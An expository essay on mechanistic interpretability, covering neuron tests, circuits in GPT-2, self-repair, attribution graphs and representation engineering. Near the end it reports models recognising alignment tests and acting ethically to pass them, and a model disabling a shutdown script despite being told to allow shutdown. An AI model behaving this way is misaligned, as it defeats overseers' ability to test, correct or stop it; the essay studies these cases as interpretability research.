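The first test bears on the premise of countless weak connections. In each layer, the experts selected for a token contain 4,096 neurons. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest activations and set the other 92.2 per cent to zero, which raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. If the model's predictions had depended mainly on the combined effect of thousands of weak activations, removing nearly all of them should have ruined the predictions.

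As with autoencoders, whether a loss of 2.9 per cent is small depends on the scale used to measure it. Under a scaling law that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, it roughly cancels the benefit of training with 1.8 times as much computation. That penalty is significant, but much smaller than the tenfold or hundredfold one that Bushnaq estimated for inserting an autoencoder into a single layer. The comparison is loose because the models and methods differ. An average over ordinary text is also weak evidence about the rare cases that worry safety researchers. Gross and colleagues found the same gap between the average and the worst case in their tiny networks.

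The strongest 320 neurons also differ from token to token. A neuron that is inactive in one sentence may be essential in the next, so the test does not reduce the number of neurons someone must understand to explain the whole model.

The pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, pointed out that Tigges and colleagues had left one always-active expert untouched. Counting that expert, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons. If one ranks all the neurons together, it needs 12 per cent to stay within the same rise in loss. The group then ran the test on 23 open models. In every family of ordinary models, without experts, the share of neurons needed fell as the models grew, but the number needed for each token rose:

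| Model family | Size in parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

A larger model uses a smaller share of its neurons on each word, but a person tracing that work has more active neurons to follow. The test shows that most weak activations can be removed, but not how the strong ones combine. The 286,000 neurons in the largest Gemma model form about 41 billion pairs, and the test does not measure how many of them interact.

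inneratom-ai found another reason for caution. The neurons in experts look unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sends them. A neuron that only ever receives, say, legal terms will look like a specialist in them. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the tokens with a standard grouping method made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of the tidiness came from the sorting. The group has not yet checked this in the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself. Nor has it yet tested Cammarata's figure of 90 per cent, which it plans to do next.

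### Predicting a neuron from its description

For their second test, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later neurons use its output, then grouped these small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. This method is better than comparing lists of top sentences because it groups a neuron's activations by what they do in the network rather than by how similar the texts look to a reader. They still found some polysemantic neurons.

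They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them, and tested the descriptions in three ways:

1. A second model used the description to judge whether the neuron would activate in a passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.
2. A model used the description to estimate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these estimates in place of the real values recovered 73 per cent of the damage from ablating the neuron, measured against the most that could be restored.
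3. A model used the description to write new text. Some of it activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The last result is the most impressive because it tests the description on text that nobody had used to produce it. The first test is fairly easy because it uses random passages, which seldom have anything to do with Colorado, so even a vague description such as "American places" might do well. A high score can also be misleading when the neuron is rarely active. For example, a description might be right 95 per cent of the time, both when the neuron is active and when it is not. If the neuron is active in one passage in a thousand, that description would flag about 50 passages wrongly for each one it flagged correctly.

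The simulation covers one neuron at a time, and only its strongest activations. Tigges and colleagues find that most of a neuron's influence comes from the top and bottom 3 per cent of its range, and they report that descriptions become less precise as activations weaken. A complete decomposition would have to remain accurate when all the neurons are replaced with their described versions at once, so that the errors in one layer feed into the next. This much harder test would be the neuron-based counterpart of inserting autoencoders throughout the network.

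### Meaning in what a neuron adds

Support for neurons has also come from outside Goodfire. Shone and Dunlap, in the Anthropic Fellows Program, looked at what each neuron contributes to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for John, the writer of the fourth Gospel. The two subjects share only the name, and in both cases the neuron contributes "John" to the output. An automated description of when the neuron activates did not mention the name.

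Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. Facts were spread across neurons, and it usually took changes to many of them to make the model get one wrong, but the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact. This last finding is especially relevant because Hendrycks and Hiscott infer "no readable list of causes" from "many components contribute", whereas in these cases many components contributed and the list of causes was still readable.

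Neurons could have fairly separable meanings even if superposition occurs elsewhere in the network. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons. The residual stream is the shared list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. She argues that overlap everywhere would cause too much interference, that correcting the resulting errors would probably use more resources than it saved, and that the residual stream has a much greater need for compression. She also notes that the parameter decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues found fewer active pieces in the MLP layers than there were neurons.

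The dimensions of Qwen3-32B support her point about compression. Its residual stream has 5,120 dimensions, and the model has about 1.6 million neurons, or 320 per dimension. The neurons' output directions therefore cannot all be at right angles to one another, even if each neuron has a clear function. Balsam similarly expects researchers to need several tools, with something like block-sparse featurizers for the residual stream, parameter decomposition for attention, and the neurons more or less as they are.

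### Reactions to the Goodfire studies

Cammarata's essay drew enthusiasm and scepticism. MIT Technology Review collected several reactions in October, before the technical paper came out, and *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises them. Potts said the essay was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. Nanda called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work, and thought the essay would give the public unrealistic ideas about the field.

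Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent measure different things, so they need not conflict. The standard that Hilton's organisation set for *AlgZoo* was to estimate a network's accuracy from its weights alone. By that standard, a 16-neuron network with five roughly labelled neurons is still mostly unexplained, and a short label for nearly every neuron in Qwen3-32B would leave most of the work undone. Cammarata replied that some readers had taken his claims too far, that the good news was limited and not a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter was still an open question. The November paper answers part of Potts's complaint, since it reports measurements that others can repeat, but it deals mostly with neurons one at a time.

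Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer. It sells Silico, a research tool that uses AI agents to study and debug models, for $1,000 a month, and raised $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to The Cognitive Revolution. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has held talks with the company about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This commercial interest is a reason to give extra weight to tests by outsiders, though it doesn't make the results wrong. Such tests are possible because the Qwen models are open to download.

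One of Balsam's own examples shows that a correct label can leave out the cause of a mistake. A user says that one person has had four drinks and everyone else has had eight, and asks whether the first person should drive the others home. Models consistently say yes. A Goodfire researcher traced the mistake to a single neuron whose activation rises with the number of drinks. Its label would have been correct but would not have revealed that the neuron responded too weakly to change the answer. Strengthening the neuron's response fixed the answer without side effects.

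## Whether parts keep their roles inside language models

To explain a model's answer, researchers need more than correct labels for its parts, such as the label for the neuron that counted drinks. They also need to know how the parts affect one another and whether a part does the same job from one text to the next. They mainly investigate this by removing or altering a part and seeing what changes.

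### How GPT-2 Small finds "Mary"

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, built their test sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. In these sentences, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

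The researchers worked backwards from the output. At each step they took what one attention head sends to a later part of the model and replaced it with what the head would have sent on a sentence about three unrelated people. If the preference for "Mary" fell, that connection mattered. They found 26 heads of seven kinds:

| Kind of head | What it does in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | At the second "John", find the first one and record its position |
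| Previous-token heads | Mark the word after the first "John" as following "John" |
| Induction heads | Use that mark to locate the first "John" by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | Turn the name movers' attention away from the subject, "John" |
| Name movers | Copy the name they attend to, "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name movers | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Take over the copying if the name movers are missing |

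The heads that detect the repetition mostly pass on the name's position, with little information about which name it is. When Wang and colleagues gave the later heads a signal from sentences where the repeated name stood in a different place, the preference fell at least 88 per cent as much as when they disrupted the S-inhibition heads directly. A signal from sentences with a different repeated name in the same place had less than 8 per cent of that effect. This is good evidence of near-decomposability on this task, because later heads depend on a very simple summary of what earlier heads detected.

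The word "role" is ambiguous for the induction heads, because it can mean either the operation they perform or the purpose it serves. Earlier research had found that such heads continue repeated sequences, so that after one mention of "Harry Potter", a second "Harry" makes "Potter" more likely. In this circuit they perform the same operation, attending to the same kind of position, but the later heads use the result to avoid a name instead of repeating one.

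### What the circuit leaves out

To measure faithfulness, Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside the circuit with its average activation on sentences about three unrelated people. The right name's logit lead fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of that lead. The odds in the right name's favour fell from about 35 to 1 to about 22 to 1.

A circuit can pass this test while omitting heads that the model uses. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads was about as faithful. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness, which requires that removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model make both worse by similar amounts. This held for random sets of heads and for whole kinds of heads. But a search for the most damaging sets found some whose removal left the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart, nearly all of the original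 lead. Most of these sets mixed heads of several kinds, and nobody could say what they had in common.

The researchers also left all the MLP layers, which contain the neurons, running normally, so the 26 heads reach 87 per cent only with every neuron in the model still in place. Removing any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of them destroyed the ability. This result fits the complex-systems objection better than any other in the study, because many layers contribute, no single one after the first is indispensable, and what they do is unexplained.

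The circuit did help Wang and colleagues predict a mistake. Since the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the drink, the model gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" in 23 per cent of cases, up from 0.7 per cent. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. They acknowledged that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit, and that their analysis did not cover some of the S-inhibition heads' behaviour on these sentences.

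GPT-2 Small also makes other mistakes. Its accuracy on the prompts in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) was 79.7 per cent, and an explanation of how it succeeds does not necessarily explain why it fails on the other fifth of the prompts.

### Parts that replace each other

Wang and colleagues expected the circuit to break when they removed all three name movers at once, but the correct name's lead fell by only 5 per cent because other heads started copying the name. Of the eight backup heads they chose to study, four had already behaved much like name movers, two had been copying both names equally, and two had been copying "John". The last four heads therefore do a different job in a damaged model than in an intact one.

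McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same thing in a 7-billion-weight model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts that required a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and compared two measures of each layer's importance. The direct effect is what a layer directly adds to the score of the model's preferred word. The total effect is how far that score falls when researchers remove the layer and let the later layers run on the changed input.

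In most layers the total effect was smaller, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since removing a layer also deprives later layers of its output. After one attention layer was removed, a later one contributed more than before. Some MLP layers that normally lower the preferred word's score also lowered it less. These reactions were strongest at the middle layers, where they restored about 70 per cent of the lost score.

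This makes ablation a poor guide to how much a part contributes. Suppose one layer adds 10 points to the score for "baseball", and later layers make up 70 per cent of the loss when it is removed. Removing it then lowers the score by 3 points. Removing a layer that adds only 3 points, with nothing to compensate for it, lowers the score by the same amount, so the two layers appear equally important under ablation. The argument from countless weak connections has the same difficulty, because removing a strong connection with a good backup would also change very little.

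In the examples that McGrath and colleagues examined closely, one later attention layer reacted strongly and the other attention layers hardly changed, so self-repair does not show that everything in a model depends on everything else. They describe the layers as fairly loosely coupled, as one would expect in a nearly decomposable system. However, they measured only each layer's direct effect on one word, and did not test whether the reacting layer was also replacing information that other layers needed.

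### How reliable the repair is

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect in single attention heads on ordinary text. They swapped each head's output for its output on an unrelated passage and measured

self-repair = change in the right word's score − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from one word to the next. Sometimes the later parts overcorrected, so removing the head raised the score. No simple rule, such as "late heads are 70 per cent repaired", fitted the results.

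Some of the repair, possibly 30 per cent, came from rescaling rather than from backups. Before a model scores the possible next words, it divides its activations by a number that reflects their overall size. Removing a head usually makes the activations smaller, so the model divides what remains by a smaller number. For example, if the right word's score is 10 and the head supplies 0.5 of it, removing the head should leave 9.5. If the remaining activations also come out 2 per cent larger, the score is 9.69, and about two fifths of the damage has disappeared without any other part taking over the head's job.

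The rest came from parts that do react, including small sets of neurons that stop cancelling the output of earlier parts. The neurons that did this varied from prompt to prompt, which makes it hard to give one list of backups for each head, although the list for a single prompt may be short.

Why models repair themselves is still unclear. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network so that it learns to work without them. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, which rules it out as a general explanation. Researchers can work around self-repair by holding the later parts at their original activations, or by removing a part together with its backups. But they first have to find the backups, and the number of combinations to try grows very quickly.

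### Removing whole layers

Hendrycks and Hiscott emphasise experiments in which models keep working after entire layers are removed. In 2024 Vedang Lad and colleagues deleted layers from language models or swapped neighbouring ones, and the models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their prediction accuracy without retraining. The same year Andrey Gromov and colleagues removed up to about half the layers of some models before scores on question-answering tests dropped sharply, though they retrained the models a little to repair the damage.

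Part of the explanation is the design of these models. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so deleting one removes a single term from a long sum. Deletion would do far more damage in a network where each layer replaced the previous layer's output. The swapping result even counts slightly in favour of decomposition, since swapping two layers that depended closely on their order would do more damage.

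These experiments provide little evidence about whether individual mechanisms keep their roles. A layer contains many heads and thousands of neurons, and the model's designers chose where it begins and ends, so there is no reason to expect it to have a single function. A model's average score can also stay high when it loses a rarely used ability.

### Neighbouring layers that cancel each other

Self-repair appears when researchers damage a model, but Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a related interaction in undamaged models. They compared the directions of the layers' contributions, using a measure that is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. The measure averaged about −0.2 between neighbouring layers and sometimes reached −0.4. If two contributions are equally large, a value of −0.2 means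 that the second layer cancels a fifth of the first layer's contribution.

Five of the seven model families had this pattern, all except GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models. In OLMo 7B, it was absent after 5 per cent of training and had started to appear by 21 per cent, so the model learned it. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction accordingly. That layer cancelled some kinds of content and reinforced others. They suggest that each layer adds candidate features and the next one removes those that don't fit the context.

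Layers further apart mostly did not oppose each other. The layers form a chain in which layer 5 corrects layer 4, layer 6 corrects layer 5, and so on for about two thirds of the model. There is no obvious place to divide this chain into the groups Simon described, with strong ties within them and weak ties between them. This is a reason to doubt that single layers are natural parts, and it suggests that a feature found after one layer may be partly gone after the next. It does not rule out groups that cut across layers, like the heads in the circuit for "Mary", but that circuit comes from GPT-2, where this complication is missing.

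### The 70-billion-weight Chinchilla model

In 2023 Tom Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind used circuit analysis to study how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, gets from the right answer to its letter in a multiple-choice question. The usual methods still worked well enough to find a small set of attention heads and MLP layers that write the letter to the output.

Explaining what those parts responded to was harder. After months of work, the team had a partial account of the heads that find the correct letter. These heads seemed to track an answer's position in the list, such as whether it was second. The account worked well for the usual labels but explained only part of what the heads did when the researchers switched to random letters.

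Critics can fairly cite this as a label that fits the cases used to find it but fails on others. It is weaker evidence that the heads have no describable function. They may have used the letter as well as the position, in which case the description was too simple. The effort required is harder to dismiss, because all this work went into one narrow step of one task, and that step did not include how the model knew the answer.

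### Building an attribution graph

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tried to make this kind of work much faster. Their method, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe in full, produces a diagram of the steps behind a single word of output:

1. They train a large set of features to stand in for the neurons. Unlike the features of a sparse autoencoder, these predict what the MLP layers will output from what goes in. Each feature reads at one layer and can contribute to every later one. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024, has 30 million features.
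2. They check how well the resulting "replacement model" works. In a smaller test model with 18 layers, it chose the same next word as the original in about half of the cases, after they had left out the easiest ones.
3. They adapt it to one particular text. Wherever the features get an MLP layer's output wrong, they add an error term equal to the difference. They also copy over the original model's attention patterns, which record which earlier words each head looks at, and hold them fixed.
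4. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. With attention fixed, this is simply the first feature's activation times the weight of the connection. A feature with activation 2 and a connection of weight 0.3 contributes 0.6, and adding up all such contributions gives the later feature's total input.
5. They discard the least important features and connections, because even a short text can involve millions of connections. This typically removes nine tenths of the features and a fifth of the explained behaviour. They then group similar features by hand.
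6. They test the diagram on the original model by suppressing a group of features and checking whether the predicted changes follow.

The adapted version matches the original's output exactly only because the error terms make up the difference. These terms are the unexplained part of the calculation, and nobody can trace where they come from. Only the last step is evidence that the diagram describes the real model.

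### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". It might have memorised the answer or worked it out through Texas, and the graph contained both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "say a capital" to produce "Austin", while a weaker shortcut ran from Dallas straight to the answer. (The shortcut's strength varies with the features one includes, so "weaker" is a judgement about this simplified graph.)

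Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and left the Texas features mostly unchanged. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". On this question, the two groups are separable in much the way Simon described, because researchers can replace the features in one group without disturbing the other.

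### One addition feature in many texts

A second case is more directly relevant to whether parts keep their roles. When the model adds 36 and 59, one group of features estimates that the sum is near 92, and a separate group computes that its last digit is 5. Together they give 95. One of the features involved responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9.

Lindsey and colleagues found the same feature active in texts that contain no written sum. In a list of scientific references, it helped the model predict the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the first volume was 1959, and 1959 plus 36 is 1995. When they replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that both end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

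The model can still use the same result in different ways. Given "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards outputting "9". Other features detect that the calculation has another step, and the model uses 9 to reach 27. Burnston argued that parts with shifting roles are no obstacle if researchers can find what changes those roles, and here they found a candidate. Arithmetic is a favourable case because it has exact rules and the researchers could test a feature on all 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100. Even so, they mislabelled several addition features when they had only text examples to go on.

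In less clear-cut cases, the features are often too specific to serve as stable parts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The graphs alone do not show whether the model has a general mechanism for saying "during" that the method splits into many pieces, or produces the word in many different ways.

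### Insight on a quarter of prompts

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try. The published cases are successes, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Their most consistent finding was the complexity of the model's mechanisms, which they write "can apparently only be faithfully described using an overwhelmingly large causal graph". This is close to Hendrycks and Hiscott's own argument.

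Some failures have more to do with the method than with the model. Because the method copies the attention patterns, it cannot explain why a head attended to one position rather than another. For example, when asked for the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, the model answers "B". The graph shows that a feature marking B as correct led to this answer, but not how the model determined that B was correct. This is close to the question that the Chinchilla study left open. In other cases, such as when someone asks for harmful code in scrambled spelling, the error terms hide nearly everything.

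Other failures are better evidence of how the parts interact. Ameisen and colleagues changed activations in the adapted replacement model and in the original, and compared the results. One layer later, the directions of the resulting changes had a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical. Over more layers the differences grew, and the predicted sizes of the changes could be badly wrong. The graphs are therefore better at describing short chains of causes than at predicting what a change will do throughout the model. In a nearly decomposable system, small errors would do less damage because they would mostly stay inside one group. But the replacement model also leaves out how the original rescales its activations, which may account for much of the error in size.

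### A shared channel between many operations

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, examines how information moves between a model's operations. For every word in the vocabulary, the researchers looked for a direction in activation space that makes the model more likely to say that word, immediately or later. They averaged across a thousand texts to find directions that work in general. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 of these directions are typically active at once, and they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations.

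This small share was important for some kinds of reasoning. When the model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it represents "spider" internally without writing it. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. The same replacement can affect many operations. Replacing France with China changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, such replacements produced the expected answer 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. Countries worked best and number words worked poorly, so either the channel is less general than the best examples suggest or this method does not fully detect it.

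A representation can also matter for one task and not for another. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced its representation of "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The representation of "Spanish" was present in both tasks, presumably with the same meaning, but only the first task depended on it. Anyone who labelled it "controls the language" after the first experiment would have been wrong about the second.

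Removing the ten most active of these directions at each word also harmed some tasks far more than others. The model classified sentiment and answered standard multiple-choice questions almost as well as before, but the heaviest version of the removal brought its accuracy on two-step questions like the one about the spider close to zero. This is the best evidence so far of large-scale functional structure in a commercial model. Near-decomposability requires that operations can depend on a short summary of one another's results and are otherwise separate. A narrow shared channel meets the first requirement, but the study, by its own account, offers no evidence of clearly separate modules outside the channel, where at least nine tenths of the variation lies.

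### From one word to many

Each attribution graph explains one word. Lindsey and colleagues say the overall picture in a successful graph is usually clear within one or two hours, before further tests. At that rate, analyzing a thousand-word answer would take at least a thousand hours, plus the time needed to connect the graphs.

Researchers can use rhyming verse to study something longer, because the end of a line constrains the words before it. After a first line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active in Claude 3.5 Haiku before it began the second line. Lindsey and colleagues injected a different planned word into 25 poems, and the model ended its line with that word in 70 per cent of cases. They found such plans in only about half the poems they examined, though their features may have missed some. The 2026 study found the same kind of planning in a newer model,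 which already represented "fight" as the rhyme at the start of the second line. Exchanging "fight" for "light" at every position in the text changed "the coming fight" to "the morning light", so the plan affected an earlier word as well as the rhyme.

These experiments show that one identifiable part can organise several words, which a word-by-word account would not show. But a line of verse is very short compared with the text an agent handles when it writes for hours and reads web pages along the way. Text length may affect how the parts interact. Patrawala and colleagues found that the number of corrections between neighbouring layers at each word or piece of a word rose by about one for every thousand words or pieces before it.

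In longer tasks, the model relies partly on what it has already written. When researchers removed the active directions from the shared channel, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better on mathematics problems if it wrote out its steps than if it had to answer at once. Anyone can read these steps, but they may not describe what happens inside the model. After adding 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had carried the 1, while the graph of its computation showed the rough estimate and the separate calculation of the last digit.

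## What researchers propose if explanation stays partial

Anthropic's graphs explain one word at a time and give satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts. Researchers disagree about what to do when explanations are this incomplete. Some now study larger units or averages. Others keep the original goal and hope to reach it with better methods or with AI systems working as researchers.

### Steering with a single direction

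Representation engineering, which Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, begins with a concept and looks for the overall pattern of activity that goes with it. In the simplest version, researchers run a model on prompts where the concept applies and on similar prompts where it does not. They record the activations at one layer and take the difference between the averages:

v = (average activations with the concept) − (average activations without it).

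The result, v, is a direction in activation space. Researchers can detect the concept by measuring how far the model's activations lie along v, and they can steer the model by adding or subtracting a multiple of v while it runs.

Suppose a layer had only two activations, which averaged (3, 1) on prompts describing a test and (1, 1) on prompts from real users. Then v, the difference between these averages, is (2, 0), and subtracting it from the state (3, 5) gives (1, 5). The first activation now matches its average for real users, and the second is unchanged. But if the test prompts were also more formal, v would mix formality with testing, and subtracting it would change both.

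Anthropic used this method in 2025, after its alignment tests found a misalignment rate of 0 per cent in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how the researchers contrasted prompts about being in a test with prompts about talking to a real user, then subtracted the resulting direction. The measured rate rose to roughly 8 per cent, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple subtraction.

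The model's true rate could be higher than 8 per cent, because subtracting the direction only partly solved the problem. It could also be lower, if the subtraction weakened something else too, such as the model's general caution.

Steering is also less dependable than this case suggests. In 2024 Daniel Tan and colleagues found that the effect of a steering vector varied widely across inputs, and that for several concepts a reasonable change in the prompt could make it fail.

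Hendrycks and Hiscott offer representation engineering as an alternative to looking for small parts, but it still relies on a kind of decomposition. Subtracting v is only useful if the model's awareness of being tested can change while most of its other abilities stay the same, which is Simon's near-decomposability applied to one large part. The method differs from circuit analysis mainly in leaving more unexplained, since v does not explain how the model recognises a test or why recognising one changes its behaviour. The result with Sonnet 4.5 therefore supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's advice about what scale to work at. It fits less well with their view that behaviour comes from countless weak causes, because one direction made a large difference.

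### A physics of learning

Physicists predict the pressure of a gas without tracking each molecule. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, published in April 2026 by fourteen researchers, argues that a similar theory of neural networks is emerging and proposes calling it "learning mechanics". The theory would describe how training proceeds and predict coarse statistics of the result, aiming for accuracy on average rather than worst-case guarantees. The paper agrees with the critics that networks are complex, but cites researchers' ability to inspect them as a reason for optimism.

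One of its most practical examples concerns the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Theorists write it as

learning rate = η₀ × (width of the network)^c

and work out c by studying what happens as the width grows without limit. They keep the choice of c under which a very wide network still learns new features. If c were −1, for instance, a network ten times as wide would need a tenth of the learning rate. Engineers can then find η₀ by trial and error on a small, cheap network and use it on a large one. In experiments with transformers of different widths, the best learning rate fell as the width grew under the standard set-up, but the best η₀ stayed nearly constant under this one.

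So theorists can predict something useful about a very complex system without describing any of its neurons. But the derivation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and it does not fully explain how well the method works on real ones. Other regularities have no derivation at all. For example, a model's loss falls as a power of its size, so each doubling in size might cut the loss by 7 per cent, but no theory can reliably predict that figure for realistic models before anyone trains them.

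The approach has a weakness in safety work, because an average gives little information about the rare cases that worry Hendrycks and Hiscott. The paper also acknowledges that such a theory would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. It therefore divides the questions among different sciences, with learning mechanics as the physics of deep learning, mechanistic interpretability as its biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals as its psychology.

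Learning mechanics could still help settle whether networks divide into parts. Interpretability researchers assume, among other things, that a circuit occupies a small share of the network and that complicated computations are built from simpler ones. The paper proposes using the training process and the data to derive when such assumptions hold. Simon made such an argument for organisms, but nobody has yet made one for trained networks.

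Explanations would also be more useful if they carried over from one model to another. The paper reviews evidence that networks with different designs, or trained on different data, develop similar representations, and that the similarity grows as models improve. The apparent strength of this convergence depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity, and the paper lists the choice of measure as an open problem.

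### Google DeepMind's change of aim

In December 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives several reasons. Models had become capable enough for researchers to study worrying behaviour directly. Most existing techniques worked poorly on the behaviour that now mattered, which involved large models acting as agents in complex environments and reasoning at length. The team was also disappointed with the progress of ambitious interpretability research, including its own.

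These reasons are practical, and the announcement says that more ambitious goals might still work with time and investment. It is evidence, from people who had tried hard to achieve full explanation, that this goal is impractical for now, but it neither supports nor weakens the claim that full explanation is impossible.

The team now starts from a goal that matters for safety, such as making future models believe that no one is testing them, and looks for a "proxy task" that tracks the goal and can be measured on current models. It adopted this approach after its experience with sparse autoencoders. Nanda recalls spending the first half of 2024 making them reconstruct activations more accurately, and learning little about whether they were useful. Trying them on specific tasks was much more informative. They were good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of, but simpler methods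 did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

The team also recommends trying the easiest method first. In one study, a model solving mathematics problems in a computer terminal was told that it would be shut down if it asked for the next problem. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after being asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning, which suggested that the model was confused because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they added an instruction that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. This is good evidence that the behavior had a harmless explanation, and the researchers obtained it without looking inside the model. The same approach would be much less useful with a model whose written reasoning left out the reasons for its behavior.

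A proxy task can also fail to measure what researchers care about. The team gives the example of a lie detector that only catches explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss any strategic deception. The team also tries to learn within two weeks whether a line of research is promising, but a method that might eventually produce real understanding could do worse than a simple baseline at first.

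One commenter made a broader version of this objection, asking readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them. The team concedes that undirected research may produce the most important insights. Its members disagree about how much of it to do, but they think the field already does too much, because many researchers enjoy it most. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. A long-standing sceptic, who had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of research problems in AI safety, thanked Nanda for announcing the change openly and called the outcome "entirely foreseeable".

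### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao of OpenAI made the opposite case the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He first argues that different internal mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so tests of behaviour alone may not reveal whether a model is scheming. He compares such tests to looking for a bug by having a program print a few values at a time, where each run gives a small and possibly misleading clue. A debugger, which lets a programmer inspect the program as it runs, often exposes several false assumptions at once.

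His second argument is that future AI systems may be very different from current ones. If developers don't understand why a safety method works, they cannot tell when it will stop working. A deep understanding would at least give them a better idea of which changes might break it.

Gao argues that ambitious research can measure its progress, despite complaints that it can't. Researchers can test descriptions of features by using them to simulate the features' activations, as Tigges and colleagues later did for neurons. They can also use causal scrubbing, which swaps in activations from other inputs that an explanation treats as equivalent. If the explanation is right, the swap shouldn't hurt the model's performance. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests that Gao and others can think of, so researchers have to use weaker tests. Gao sees plenty of room for measurable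 progress in this, but a critic could fairly cite it as a sign of how far away the goal is.

He has made progress. The 26 attention heads that pick out "Mary" in GPT-2 Small have 64 channels each, or 1,664 in all. The weight-sparse models do tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The test of the newer circuits is also slightly stricter. Kevin Wang and colleagues replaced the heads outside their circuit with averages over similar sentences, which still contained whatever information the sentences had in common. Gao's team used averages over all kinds of training text, which removes most of that shared information.

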